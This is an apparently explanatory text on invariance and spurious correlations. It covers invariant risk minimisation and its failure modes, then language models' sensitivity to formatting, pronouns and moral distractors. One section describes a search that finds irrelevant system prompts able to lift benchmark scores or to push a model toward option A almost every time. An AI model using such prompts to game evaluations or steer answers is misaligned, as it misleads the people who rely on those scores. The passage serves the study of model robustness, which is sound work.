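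Pretrained weights also blur the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that the usual definition of these tests doesn't address pretrained weights, and that information about the test domain may leak into the weights. For instance, a network pretrained on a million photographs has already seen photographs before it is tested on them as the unseen style in PACS.

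Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested vision-language models, which can classify images without further training, on their selected subsets. Across five datasets, the correlations between these models' accuracy on the familiar data and on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't treat this as evidence of robustness, because the models may never have trained on either set, which would make both unfamiliar, or may have trained on the public datasets themselves, which would make both familiar.

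## Invariant risk minimisation: learning from several environments

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal a problem only after the model has been trained, but a developer who starts with data from several hospitals can use the differences between them during training. If a marker is a strong clue to pneumonia at one hospital and a weak one at another, while a sign in the lungs is an equally good clue at both, the developer can infer that the marker is less reliable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds on this idea. The extra environments provide information that no single distribution contains, as the impossibility theorem described earlier showed.

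The developer has to keep a record of where each case came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy this record by shuffling their data. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, the popular dataset derived from it, gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. Splitting shuffled data at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution.

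### Invariant causal prediction

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, a method that Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016. The method assumes that the direct causes of an outcome affect it in the same way in every environment, although everything else may vary. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as a search through subsets of the input variables. For each subset, the method fits a separate regression in every environment and checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, have the same distribution in all of them.

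Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$, of an outcome $Y$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best regression coefficients for each choice of inputs.

| Inputs | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
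|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on $X_1$, 0.909 on $X_2$ | 0.048 on $X_1$, 0.952 on $X_2$ |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data puts most of the weight on $X_2$, because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ more precisely. If something other than $Y$ determined $X_2$ in a later environment, the model's error could be arbitrarily large. Minimising the loss in the worst training environment doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimising any such average favours $X_2$ here.

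Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to images because it needs input variables that are causally related to one another, which pixels aren't. The original version also covers only linear models, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables have more than a million. Even in this small example, the method would reject the right answer, because the residuals from the regression on $X_1$ are distributed differently in the two environments, with a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other.

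### The two-level objective and IRMv1

IRM learns a summary of the input instead of choosing among given variables. As before, the classifier $w$ acts on the representation $\Phi$, and $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss over the set of training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

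The problem has two levels because the constraint contains a minimisation of its own. For each candidate $\Phi$, the computer would have to find the best classifier in each environment and check that one classifier is best in all of them. This is too slow for a neural network, whose representation changes at every training step.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment does not work as the penalty in the example above. Suppose the representation consists of $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where training can adjust the number $c$. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier in each environment gives $cX_2$ an ever larger weight to compensate. The distance therefore grows as the representation approaches the right one, and drops to zero only when $c$ is exactly zero.

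They use a gradient instead. Since any rescaling of the classifier can be undone by rescaling the representation, they also fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the model's output directly. The practical version, called IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The first term is the loss that ordinary training minimises. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ changes as all the model's outputs are multiplied by a number rising slightly above 1. If it is zero, no such rescaling would improve the model in that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

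For a yes-or-no label $Y$, coded 1 or 0, the output $\Phi(X)$ is a log odds (the logarithm of the odds of a yes). If $p(X)$ is the corresponding probability, the gradient of the log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}^e\left[(p(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)\right]$$

This is positive if the model's probabilities are too extreme overall in environment $e$ and negative if they are not extreme enough. A model that is overconfident at one hospital and underconfident at another incurs a penalty at both.

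### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on MNIST digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit matched the label in 75% of cases. They then chose colours that matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matched in only 10%.

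The penalty can distinguish the clues because their best weights behave differently across environments. Each clue is coded as +1 if it points to one class and −1 if it points to the other. When the classes are equally common, the best weight for a clue that matches the label with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Clue | Matches label (training) | Best weight (training) | Matches label (test) |
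|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% and 75% | ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 3 = 1.10 | 75% |
| Colour | 80% and 90% | ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 9 = 2.20 | 10% |

No single weight on colour is best in both environments. For a model that uses only colour, the best weight on the pooled data is 1.73, which corresponds to a probability of 85%. The gradient is the weight times the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, so it is $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) = 0.087$ in the first environment and $-0.087$ in the second. The penalty is the sum of the squared gradients, 0.015. For a model that uses only the digit, with a weight of 1.10, the penalty is zero.

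The colour model has the lower log loss, though, at 0.845 nats summed over the two environments, compared with 1.125 for the digit model. The digit model therefore has the lower objective value only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. A developer who sets $\lambda$ too low gets a model that still relies on colour.

The table gives the average accuracies over ten runs, along with two theoretical values.

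| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant model (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing (theoretical) | 50% | 50% |

The network trained with IRM relied mostly on the digit, whereas the one trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on the colour. IRM did not require anyone to identify colour as the nuisance, but someone had to remove the colour to train the greyscale network. The IRM network was still about four percentage points less accurate in the test environment than in training, so it probably still depended somewhat on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that they had too few cases with extreme outputs to estimate how the environments differed at those outputs.

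Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, report that the original experiment tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. This gave IRM an advantage, because a developer without the test environment couldn't choose settings that way. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with a squared-error loss and found that IRMv1 usually still had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But when they chose the network that did best on the training objective, its test loss was notably higher than that of a model that gives the same neutral output for every input.

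### Shifts that make no difference to IRM

IRM and ordinary training should produce different models on the coloured digits. But Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that both methods approach the same model as the data increase under covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes. They also need similar amounts of data to do so.

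IRM and ordinary training differ if the nuisance is an effect of the label, or if a hidden common cause links the two. For linear and polynomial models of these cases, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM gets close to the desired predictor with enough data, while ordinary training remains biased however much data it has. The guarantee requires on the order of $n^p$ environments, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. They also tested both methods on four versions of the coloured digits. IRM did much better on three, and neither method was clearly better on the fourth, which had covariate shift.

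Ahuja and colleagues add that many datasets may contain no features caused by the label. When people label photographs by looking at them, the photograph causes the label, and the rule they follow may be much the same in every environment. This may be another reason why IRM and similar methods have rarely beaten ordinary training on DomainBed.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, a label $y$ of +1 or −1 produces two groups of normally distributed features. The $d_c$ core features have an average of $y\mu_c$ in every environment. The $d_e$ nuisance features have an average of $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ differs between environments. The input is a function of all these features, and their values can in principle be recovered from it. The analysis assumes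 unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, to separate the method's faults from the effects of limited data.

If that function and the representation are both linear, the best model that ignores the nuisance features is the solution to IRM's two-level problem if and only if

$$E > d_e$$

With fewer environments, the solution uses nuisance features and has a lower training loss than the model that ignores them.

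Unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose a model sees two nuisance features, the darkness of a marker and the brightness of the image, each with a variance of 1. Among patients with pneumonia, darkness averages 1 and brightness averages 3 at the first hospital, while darkness averages 3 and brightness averages 1 at the second. For patients without pneumonia, the averages are the negatives of these.

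| Feature | Best weight, hospital 1 | Best weight, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 2 | 6 |
| Brightness | 6 | 2 |
| Marker + brightness | 4 | 4 |

Neither feature alone has a stable link to the label, but their sum does, so IRM keeps the sum. Suppose a third training hospital has averages of 2 and 4. The best weight on the sum there is 6, and no other combination of the two features has the same best weight at all three hospitals. In general, a stable combination has $d_e$ numbers to choose and must satisfy one equation per environment. A solution exists as long as there are no more equations than numbers and no hospital's averages are a combination of the others'. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct the solution the same way in their proof.

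They also show that when $E \le d_e$, a model that uses only nuisance features can satisfy IRM's constraint. This model makes fewer errors than the best model of the core features in every training environment where the combined nuisance is the stronger clue.

The result fits the coloured digits, where colour was the only nuisance and two environments were enough to expose it. Medical images are harder because a scanner can affect contrast, sharpness, noise and many other properties, and few studies include more hospitals than there are such properties. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for linear models that also needs more environments as the problem grows. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

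### Invariance that ends near the training data

More environments may not solve the problem for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a counterexample. For each class in each training environment, they draw a ball around the average nuisance values, large enough to contain nearly all the cases. Their model uses only the core features inside these balls and gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model everywhere else.

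Normally distributed data with many dimensions lie at a predictable distance from their average, so very few training cases fall outside the balls. With a variance of 1, the share outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 nuisance dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about one case in 37 trillion. The penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so on any realistic training set the model looks exactly like the ideal invariant one.

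If the averages at a new hospital are far enough from those at every training hospital, almost all its patients fall outside the balls, and for them the model makes the same predictions as an ordinary model trained without IRM. If the nuisance links are also strongly reversed, and the ordinary model did reasonably well in each training environment, the IRM model is wrong on nearly 97.5% of cases or more. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove similar results for several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences between the losses in different environments.

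The theorem proves that such a model exists and that it scores almost the same as the right one on IRM's objective. It doesn't prove that training would find this model, and nothing obvious would lead a network to learn such an artificial rule. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. Held-out tests have the same weakness, because the training data barely restrict what the model does on inputs far from those it was trained on.

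### A penalty that misses the invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs with only two clues, unlimited data and environments that overlap completely. They reduced each coloured digit to two numbers, $X_1$ for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour, each +1 or −1. The label $Y$ is also +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best output for a case is then the average label of cases with the same clues.

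In the original setting, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ finds the right model. Kamath and colleagues then made the digit a stronger clue than the colour. The digit matches the label in 90% of cases in both training and test, while the colour matches it in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments and 10% at test. IRMv1 now fails, although one would expect this setting to be easier. The table shows its output in the limit of an infinite $\lambda$ for cases where the digit points to +1.

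| Colour | IRMv1's output | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with digit | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Contradicts digit | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The average label in each row differs between the environments, so this predictor is not invariant. The penalty is still zero, because it measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the loss. In both environments the outputs are slightly too high when the clues agree and too low when they conflict, and the two errors cancel exactly. A true test of invariance would have to check each output value separately.

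Changing the colour moves this model's output by 0.66, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training and zero for the ideal invariant model. So the penalty increased the dependence on colour, and Kamath and colleagues found that this dependence grew steadily as they raised $\lambda$.

| Model | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
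| IRMv1, infinite $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Ideal invariant model | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding more environments of the same kind does not help IRMv1 rule this model out. For a fixed set of outputs, the gradient changes linearly with the share of cases where the colour contradicts the label, so if it is zero for two different shares, it is zero for all of them. IRMv1 ranks this model above the ideal one as long as the colour contradicts the label in no more than 28% of training cases on average.

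The failure was less severe in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these percentages, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each method. IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, so the penalty brought no benefit but did no clear harm. The predicted harm was more apparent in a network that processed colour separately from shape, a design closer to the two-number version.

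They identified two more problems. The first is that limited data make every measured link differ slightly between environments, so a truly stable feature no longer looks exactly stable. In a case where IRMv1 should have succeeded, changing the percentages by half a point or less made the infinite-$\lambda$ model output zero for everything. The developer has to choose a $\lambda$ large enough to discourage the nuisance but small enough to tolerate such noise, and there is no known principled way to do so. The second problem is that when several invariant predictors exist, even the exact two-level version can choose badly, because it picks the one with the lowest loss in the training environments, and another may have a lower loss elsewhere.

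### Diverse environments and a possible computational barrier

Recent theoretical work has shifted its focus from the number of environments to how much they differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures this difference with a separation parameter $\gamma$. In the simplest case, each nuisance feature is averaged within each environment over examples with the same core features, and $\gamma$ is the largest difference in any one feature's average between two environments.

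The analysis assumes that the data are normally distributed, that the label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and that the core features have the same distribution everywhere. If the environments differ only in how the label affects the nuisance features, and $\gamma$ is zero, no amount of data can identify the core features. When the environments do differ, the number of cases needed from each one is proportional to

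$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the total number of dimensions, $k$ is the number of core dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data required. This formula needs a further assumption, that the environments differ in every nuisance direction and not just in a few. Meeting it takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, one more than the number of nuisance dimensions, which is the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

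Even with enough data, finding the core direction may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes problems in which an exhaustive search can find the single core direction from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can find it from a similar amount. An algorithm is usually called fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such problems can arise with only two environments.

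This barrier holds only if finding a few predictive variables hidden among many is hard, which the researchers state as a hypothesis. Results on related problems motivate the hypothesis, but the researchers do not claim that it follows from those results. The barrier also concerns the worst case. Fast methods succeed if, for example, the nuisance features have clearly varying correlations with the label and the core features have stable ones.

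The simulations illustrate both points. With 20 features, four of them core, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as exhaustive search. In another simulation, the method found 20% of the core features when $\gamma$ was 0.1, which is what guessing would give, and 100% when $\gamma$ was 0.6.

The experiments on images are less convincing evidence for the role of diversity.

| Worst-case accuracy | Ordinary training | IRM |
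|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, low diversity | 54% | 61% |
| Coloured digits, high diversity | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA, low diversity | 76% | 82% |
| CelebA, high diversity | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds, low diversity | 68% | 74% |
| Waterbirds, high diversity | 84% | 86% |

Ordinary training ignores the boundaries between environments, so it cannot use their diversity, yet it improved about as much as IRM or more. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting also had a much weaker spurious correlation, which would make the task easier for any method. On the digits, IRM was seven points ahead even when $\gamma$ was zero. The environments then contain no information about which clue is stable, so something other than the theory must explain that lead.

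The study offers a simple check to make before using IRM. The developer trains a network normally and measures how strongly each of its internal features correlates with the label in each environment. If the correlations hardly differ between environments, collecting data from a different kind of source will probably help more than collecting more from the existing sources.

### Shortcuts in text

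Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRM's success depends on how a spurious correlation arises. They used three text collections with equally common classes: about 100,000 book reviews to classify as helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles in four categories, and 87,533 film descriptions to classify as thriller or romance. They created a shortcut in each collection in three ways:

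- The label determined the shortcut. They inserted a word associated with one class before common words such as "the", and it agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- A hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted feature. The feature misreported that cause in 1% of cases in one environment and 10% in the other.
- Selection created the link. They left the texts unchanged but kept a biased sample, in which 70% or 90% of the texts had a feature that agreed with the label.

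In the test environment, the shortcut always led to the wrong answer. Both methods used the same frozen language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear layer on top. Any difference between them therefore came from the training objective.

On the test data, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new texts from the training environments, where the shortcut still holds, it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

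The design suited IRM well because the researchers made the shortcut vary between the two environments and reversed it completely at test, which gives IRM the most to gain. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work in which IRM helped little when the environments were the natural genres of MultiNLI, such as fiction or telephone conversations, but did better when researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias. They also tried less artificial shortcuts, including the association between gender and profession in biographies. They conclude that IRM can reduce reliance on these too, but that the penalty needs careful tuning when the feature has real meaning for the task.

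A linear layer on frozen features also avoids the nonlinear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. The results are good evidence that IRM can remove a shortcut whose strength varies between the training environments, however the shortcut arose. They provide less evidence about fully trained networks and about environments that nobody designed.

### Invariant predictors that lack output invariance

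IRM compares how well one classifier fits different environments. It never compares the outputs for two versions of the same input, so it does not enforce output invariance. If a nuisance has the same link to the label in every training environment, IRM keeps it.

Suppose the colour of the digits had matched the label in 85% of cases in both training environments. The best weight on colour would be 1.73 in both, and the best weight on the digit would still be 1.10. A model with these weights has no penalty and the lowest possible loss, so IRM and ordinary training give the same result. If the digit and colour of an image both point to the class 5–9, the model gives that class a probability of 94%. Changing only the colour lowers the probability to 35%. Changing the colour flips every decision, so the model's accuracy is 10% when the colour matches the label in only 10% of test cases.

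Likewise, IRM does not penalise the comment filter described earlier for using the word "gay" if the word predicts the label equally well on every website in the training data. It also does not penalise the collapsed-lung classifier for using the chest tube if doctors at every training hospital insert one. Kamath and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about how environments can vary, a link that is stable across even infinitely many training environments is not guaranteed to be stable elsewhere.

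A model can also have output invariance without being an invariant predictor. Model A uses only the lung sign, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, so changing the hospital's marker never changes its output. But in the study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. At those rates, the probability that a patient with the sign has pneumonia is 91% at Mount Sinai and 19% at NIH. No single predicted probability is best at both hospitals, so IRM penalises the use of the sign. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced in every environment.

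On those X-rays, IRM might not even have discouraged a model from using the hospital. The images revealed their hospital almost perfectly, so the two hospitals' images barely overlapped. A flexible network can then recognise the hospital and give each patient the best probability for that hospital. This model is optimal at both hospitals, so its penalty is zero. Ordinary training aims for the same model. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially.

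The same problem arises when IRM is used for fairness, as Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, with each social group as an environment. The aim is to summarise each person so that the same rule for treating people, based on the summary, is best in every group. But if the input reveals the group, as a chest X-ray reveals race, the summary can include the group and still meet this condition.

A developer could solve the overlap problem by building environments that each contain patients from both hospitals, like the cohorts that Zech and colleagues assembled. Across two such cohorts, the link between hospital and illness would vary much more than the link between the lungs and illness, so IRM would tend to discard the hospital. But a developer who can build these cohorts has already identified the nuisance and recorded it for every patient, and could train on the balanced cohort instead.

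## Language models: inputs without a fixed list of variables

A credit model uses the columns its designer chose, but a language model accepts any text. That text can include the layout of a question, the name of the person asking and earlier parts of the conversation, and any of these can affect the answer even though nobody chose them as inputs.

A developer can't delete these features the way one deletes a column from a table, because every question has some layout and some tone. We can write a prompt, the text that the model receives, as $T(C, a)$, where $C$ is the content of the request, $a$ is its incidental features and the template $T$ combines them. A benchmark usually varies $C$ over many questions but keeps $a$ at one value, with a single layout, no name and no earlier conversation, so its score describes the model only at that value. If ten incidental features had three possible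 values each, every question would have 59,049 versions, and the benchmark would test only one of them. Adding questions in the same layout can't show whether the model depends on layout, just as X-rays from a hospital that uses no marker can't show whether a model depends on the marker.

### Formatting and irrelevant instructions

In 2023 Sclar, Choi and colleagues studied how sensitive language models are to the formatting of a prompt, which they treated as a spurious feature. Other researchers found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question affects which one a model picks. Some of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored, as Hua and colleagues argued in 2025. For example, a program that accepts only "(B)" marks a model wrong if a different layout leads the model to write "B is correct", even though the model chose the same option.

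These studies changed the wording or layout of a prompt but kept its instructions relevant. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) that have nothing to do with the task and still change how well a model does it. They searched for them separately for each model and benchmark:

1. A language model writes 24 instructions about matters such as tone, persona or ritual, which must avoid the subject of the benchmark.
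2. A filter rejects any instruction that contains a forbidden word. For mathematics, these include "equation", "number" and "calculate".
3. The target model answers training questions under each remaining instruction. The five instructions with the highest accuracy go back to the writer, which produces 24 variations on them. This happens three times.
4. The best instruction on a separate validation set goes on to the final test, which uses new questions.

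The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, and PromptWizard is a program that tunes a relevant prompt to each benchmark.

| Target model | Step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
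| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The same kind of search also found instructions that change which answer a model gives. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one of them led Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. These instructions focused on being first, so they were somewhat related to their purpose. The method was much less effective at making the same model answer arithmetic problems with prime numbers. It succeeded on 15.4% of questions, compared with 65.7% for a direct order.

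Some of the gains in accuracy probably come more from how the model presents its answer than from how well it reasons. Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish, with just enough English to fix the format of the answer. With these, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, about the same as with a readable irrelevant prompt (54.4%) and well above the best standard prompt (41.1%). The transfer tests also suggest that format matters. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on grade-school arithmetic with the irrelevant prompt found for that benchmark, but only 14.2% with one found for medical multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% with the medical prompt. Such low scores suggest that the models answered in the wrong form, perhaps with a letter instead of a number.

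The search keeps the best of up to 96 candidates, so it shows how far an irrelevant prompt can move a score, not how far a typical one does. Some of the test sets are also small. The GPQA scores move in steps of 1.1 points, which implies about 90 questions and a standard error of about 5 points. But even without the search, a benchmark score clearly depends on the prompt as well as the model. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the arithmetic questions ranged from 47% to 83% under seven standard, relevant prompts.

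### One uninformative sentence

A smaller change is to add one sentence before the question and leave the question itself unchanged. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, did this with 360 sentence templates, each about two people of unstated gender. In one template, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that someone has completed the repair. The model has to fill in "he" or "she" for that person, who is clearly the mechanic.

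The researchers tested each template alone and then after a sentence about the same two people, in which a pronoun refers to the other person. For the mechanic, the added sentence says that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning. The car is the customer's, so the pronoun gives no information about the mechanic's gender. As a control, they also tried two unrelated sentences without pronouns. They presented the options in one order half of the time and reversed it the other half.

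All five models, which had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, tended to repeat the gender of the irrelevant pronoun. The unrelated sentences had a much smaller effect in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Without an added sentence, the choices of four models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. With the added sentence, these correlations disappeared in nearly every case. An auditor who tested only prompts without an added sentence would have missed this and concluded that the models follow gender stereotypes.

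Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model has a fixed tendency to write "she" in a given sentence, which a nearby pronoun merely raises or lowers. If so, a developer could hope to measure that shift once and correct for it. They used Contextuality-by-Default, a method that checks whether probabilities measured in different contexts could come from one set of underlying tendencies once such shifts are allowed for. For 19% to 52% of template pairs, depending on the model, the probabilities could not. The researchers conclude that in these cases the bias has to be evaluated in each context separately.

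Those percentages count a pair as failing if it fails the check under either order of the options, so they are higher than they would be for one order. For GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of pairs failed when the masculine option came first, compared with 3% when the feminine option came first.

The task also makes a model unusually easy to sway. Nothing in the sentence determines the mechanic's gender, so a small influence can decide the answer, as the marker did for the combined X-ray model when its two clues conflicted. The researchers did not test people, who might be swayed too. But models can also be swayed when the text does determine the answer. In work by Gautam and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, the text had already established a person's pronoun, yet a single sentence about somebody else made models much worse at reusing it.

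### The dispute over moral judgement

In both of those studies, a program could check the answer. Moral questions rarely have an answer that everyone accepts, so researchers need other evidence that a model is responding to the right features of a case. They have reached conflicting conclusions.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with people. For each of 12 short moral cases, models and people listed the morally relevant features and gave a judgement with reasons. Hundreds of raters then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of several criteria. The researchers summarised the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a score $\beta$ such that

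$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

In a first experiment with published cases, four models did significantly better than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and none did worse. In a second experiment, with new cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail, three models did significantly worse than lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 above the human answers to 0.35 below them, which means raters would prefer its list to a human's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

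That reversal is less decisive than it looks. The researchers picked the best human answer for each case but used the first answer each model gave, and they acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, which may mean that the raters couldn't recognise expert work. More importantly, the two experiments used different cases, and neither compared a model's answers to the same case with and without the irrelevant detail, so another difference between the cases may have caused the drop.

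Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did compare versions of the same case. They started from 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule, for example by killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. They then stressed the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. If $a^\star$ is the action that breaks the rule and $v(x)$ is the altered version of case $x$, the shift is

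$$p(a^\star \mid v(x)) - p(a^\star \mid x)$$

They estimated each probability from 60 answers, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options so that formatting wouldn't distort the result. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers chose changes that many people consider morally relevant, so the models' shifts aren't a failure to ignore irrelevant features. In their survey of 132 people on 20 of the cases, people's answers also shifted, by 8 points when the benefits were stressed, 11 points for suffering and 12 points for closeness. Most models shifted more in response to the benefits than to suffering or closeness. Someone who thinks family ties shouldn't affect whether killing is permissible can call the models' shift for closeness a fault, but would have to call the people's shift a fault too.

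### Stable features in MORPH-1K

The most optimistic result comes from a group that includes four of the five researchers behind *Discerning What Matters*. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, suspect that unsuitable tests explain some of the recent pessimism. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 moral cases written by a language model. Each case also comes in noisy versions with additions that shouldn't matter:

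- a short emotional story, which may be positive, neutral or negative
- irrelevant details within the case
- an unrelated earlier conversation

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) took the stories from a psychological database and, to keep them morally irrelevant, removed any that were emotionally extreme or taught a lesson. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases from MORPH-1K and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

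Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of every version. Under most kinds of noise, the number of features changed significantly for most models. To compare the content of the lists, the researchers used an embedding, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each feature in one list they found the closest feature in the other, then averaged. If $e(a)$ is the embedding of feature $a$, the similarity of list $A$ to list $B$ is

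$$s(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\, \max_{b \in B}\, \cos\big(e(a), e(b)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. They calculated this in both directions. The models' average similarities between clean and noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases had similarities of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, and the researchers used these values as a floor. Every model stayed well above its own floor, so they concluded that noise affected the format of the lists more than their moral content.

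### Verdicts, counts and embeddings

How stable a model looks depends heavily on what the researcher compares. Suppose a model lists five features of a clean case. Given a noisy version of the case, it might split one feature into two, omit the feature that decided the case, or list the same five but weigh them differently. The table uses invented similarity scores. Identical features score 1, each half of a split feature scores 0.85 against the original, and the omitted feature scores 0.65 against the closest feature in the noisy list. The lists can be compared from clean to noisy or from noisy to clean, and the table gives the lower score.

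| Change in the answer | Verdict | Number of features | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature divided into two | same | 5 → 6 | 0.95 |
| Deciding feature omitted | reversed | 5 → 4 | 0.93 |
| Same features, different weights | reversed | 5 → 5 | 1.00 |

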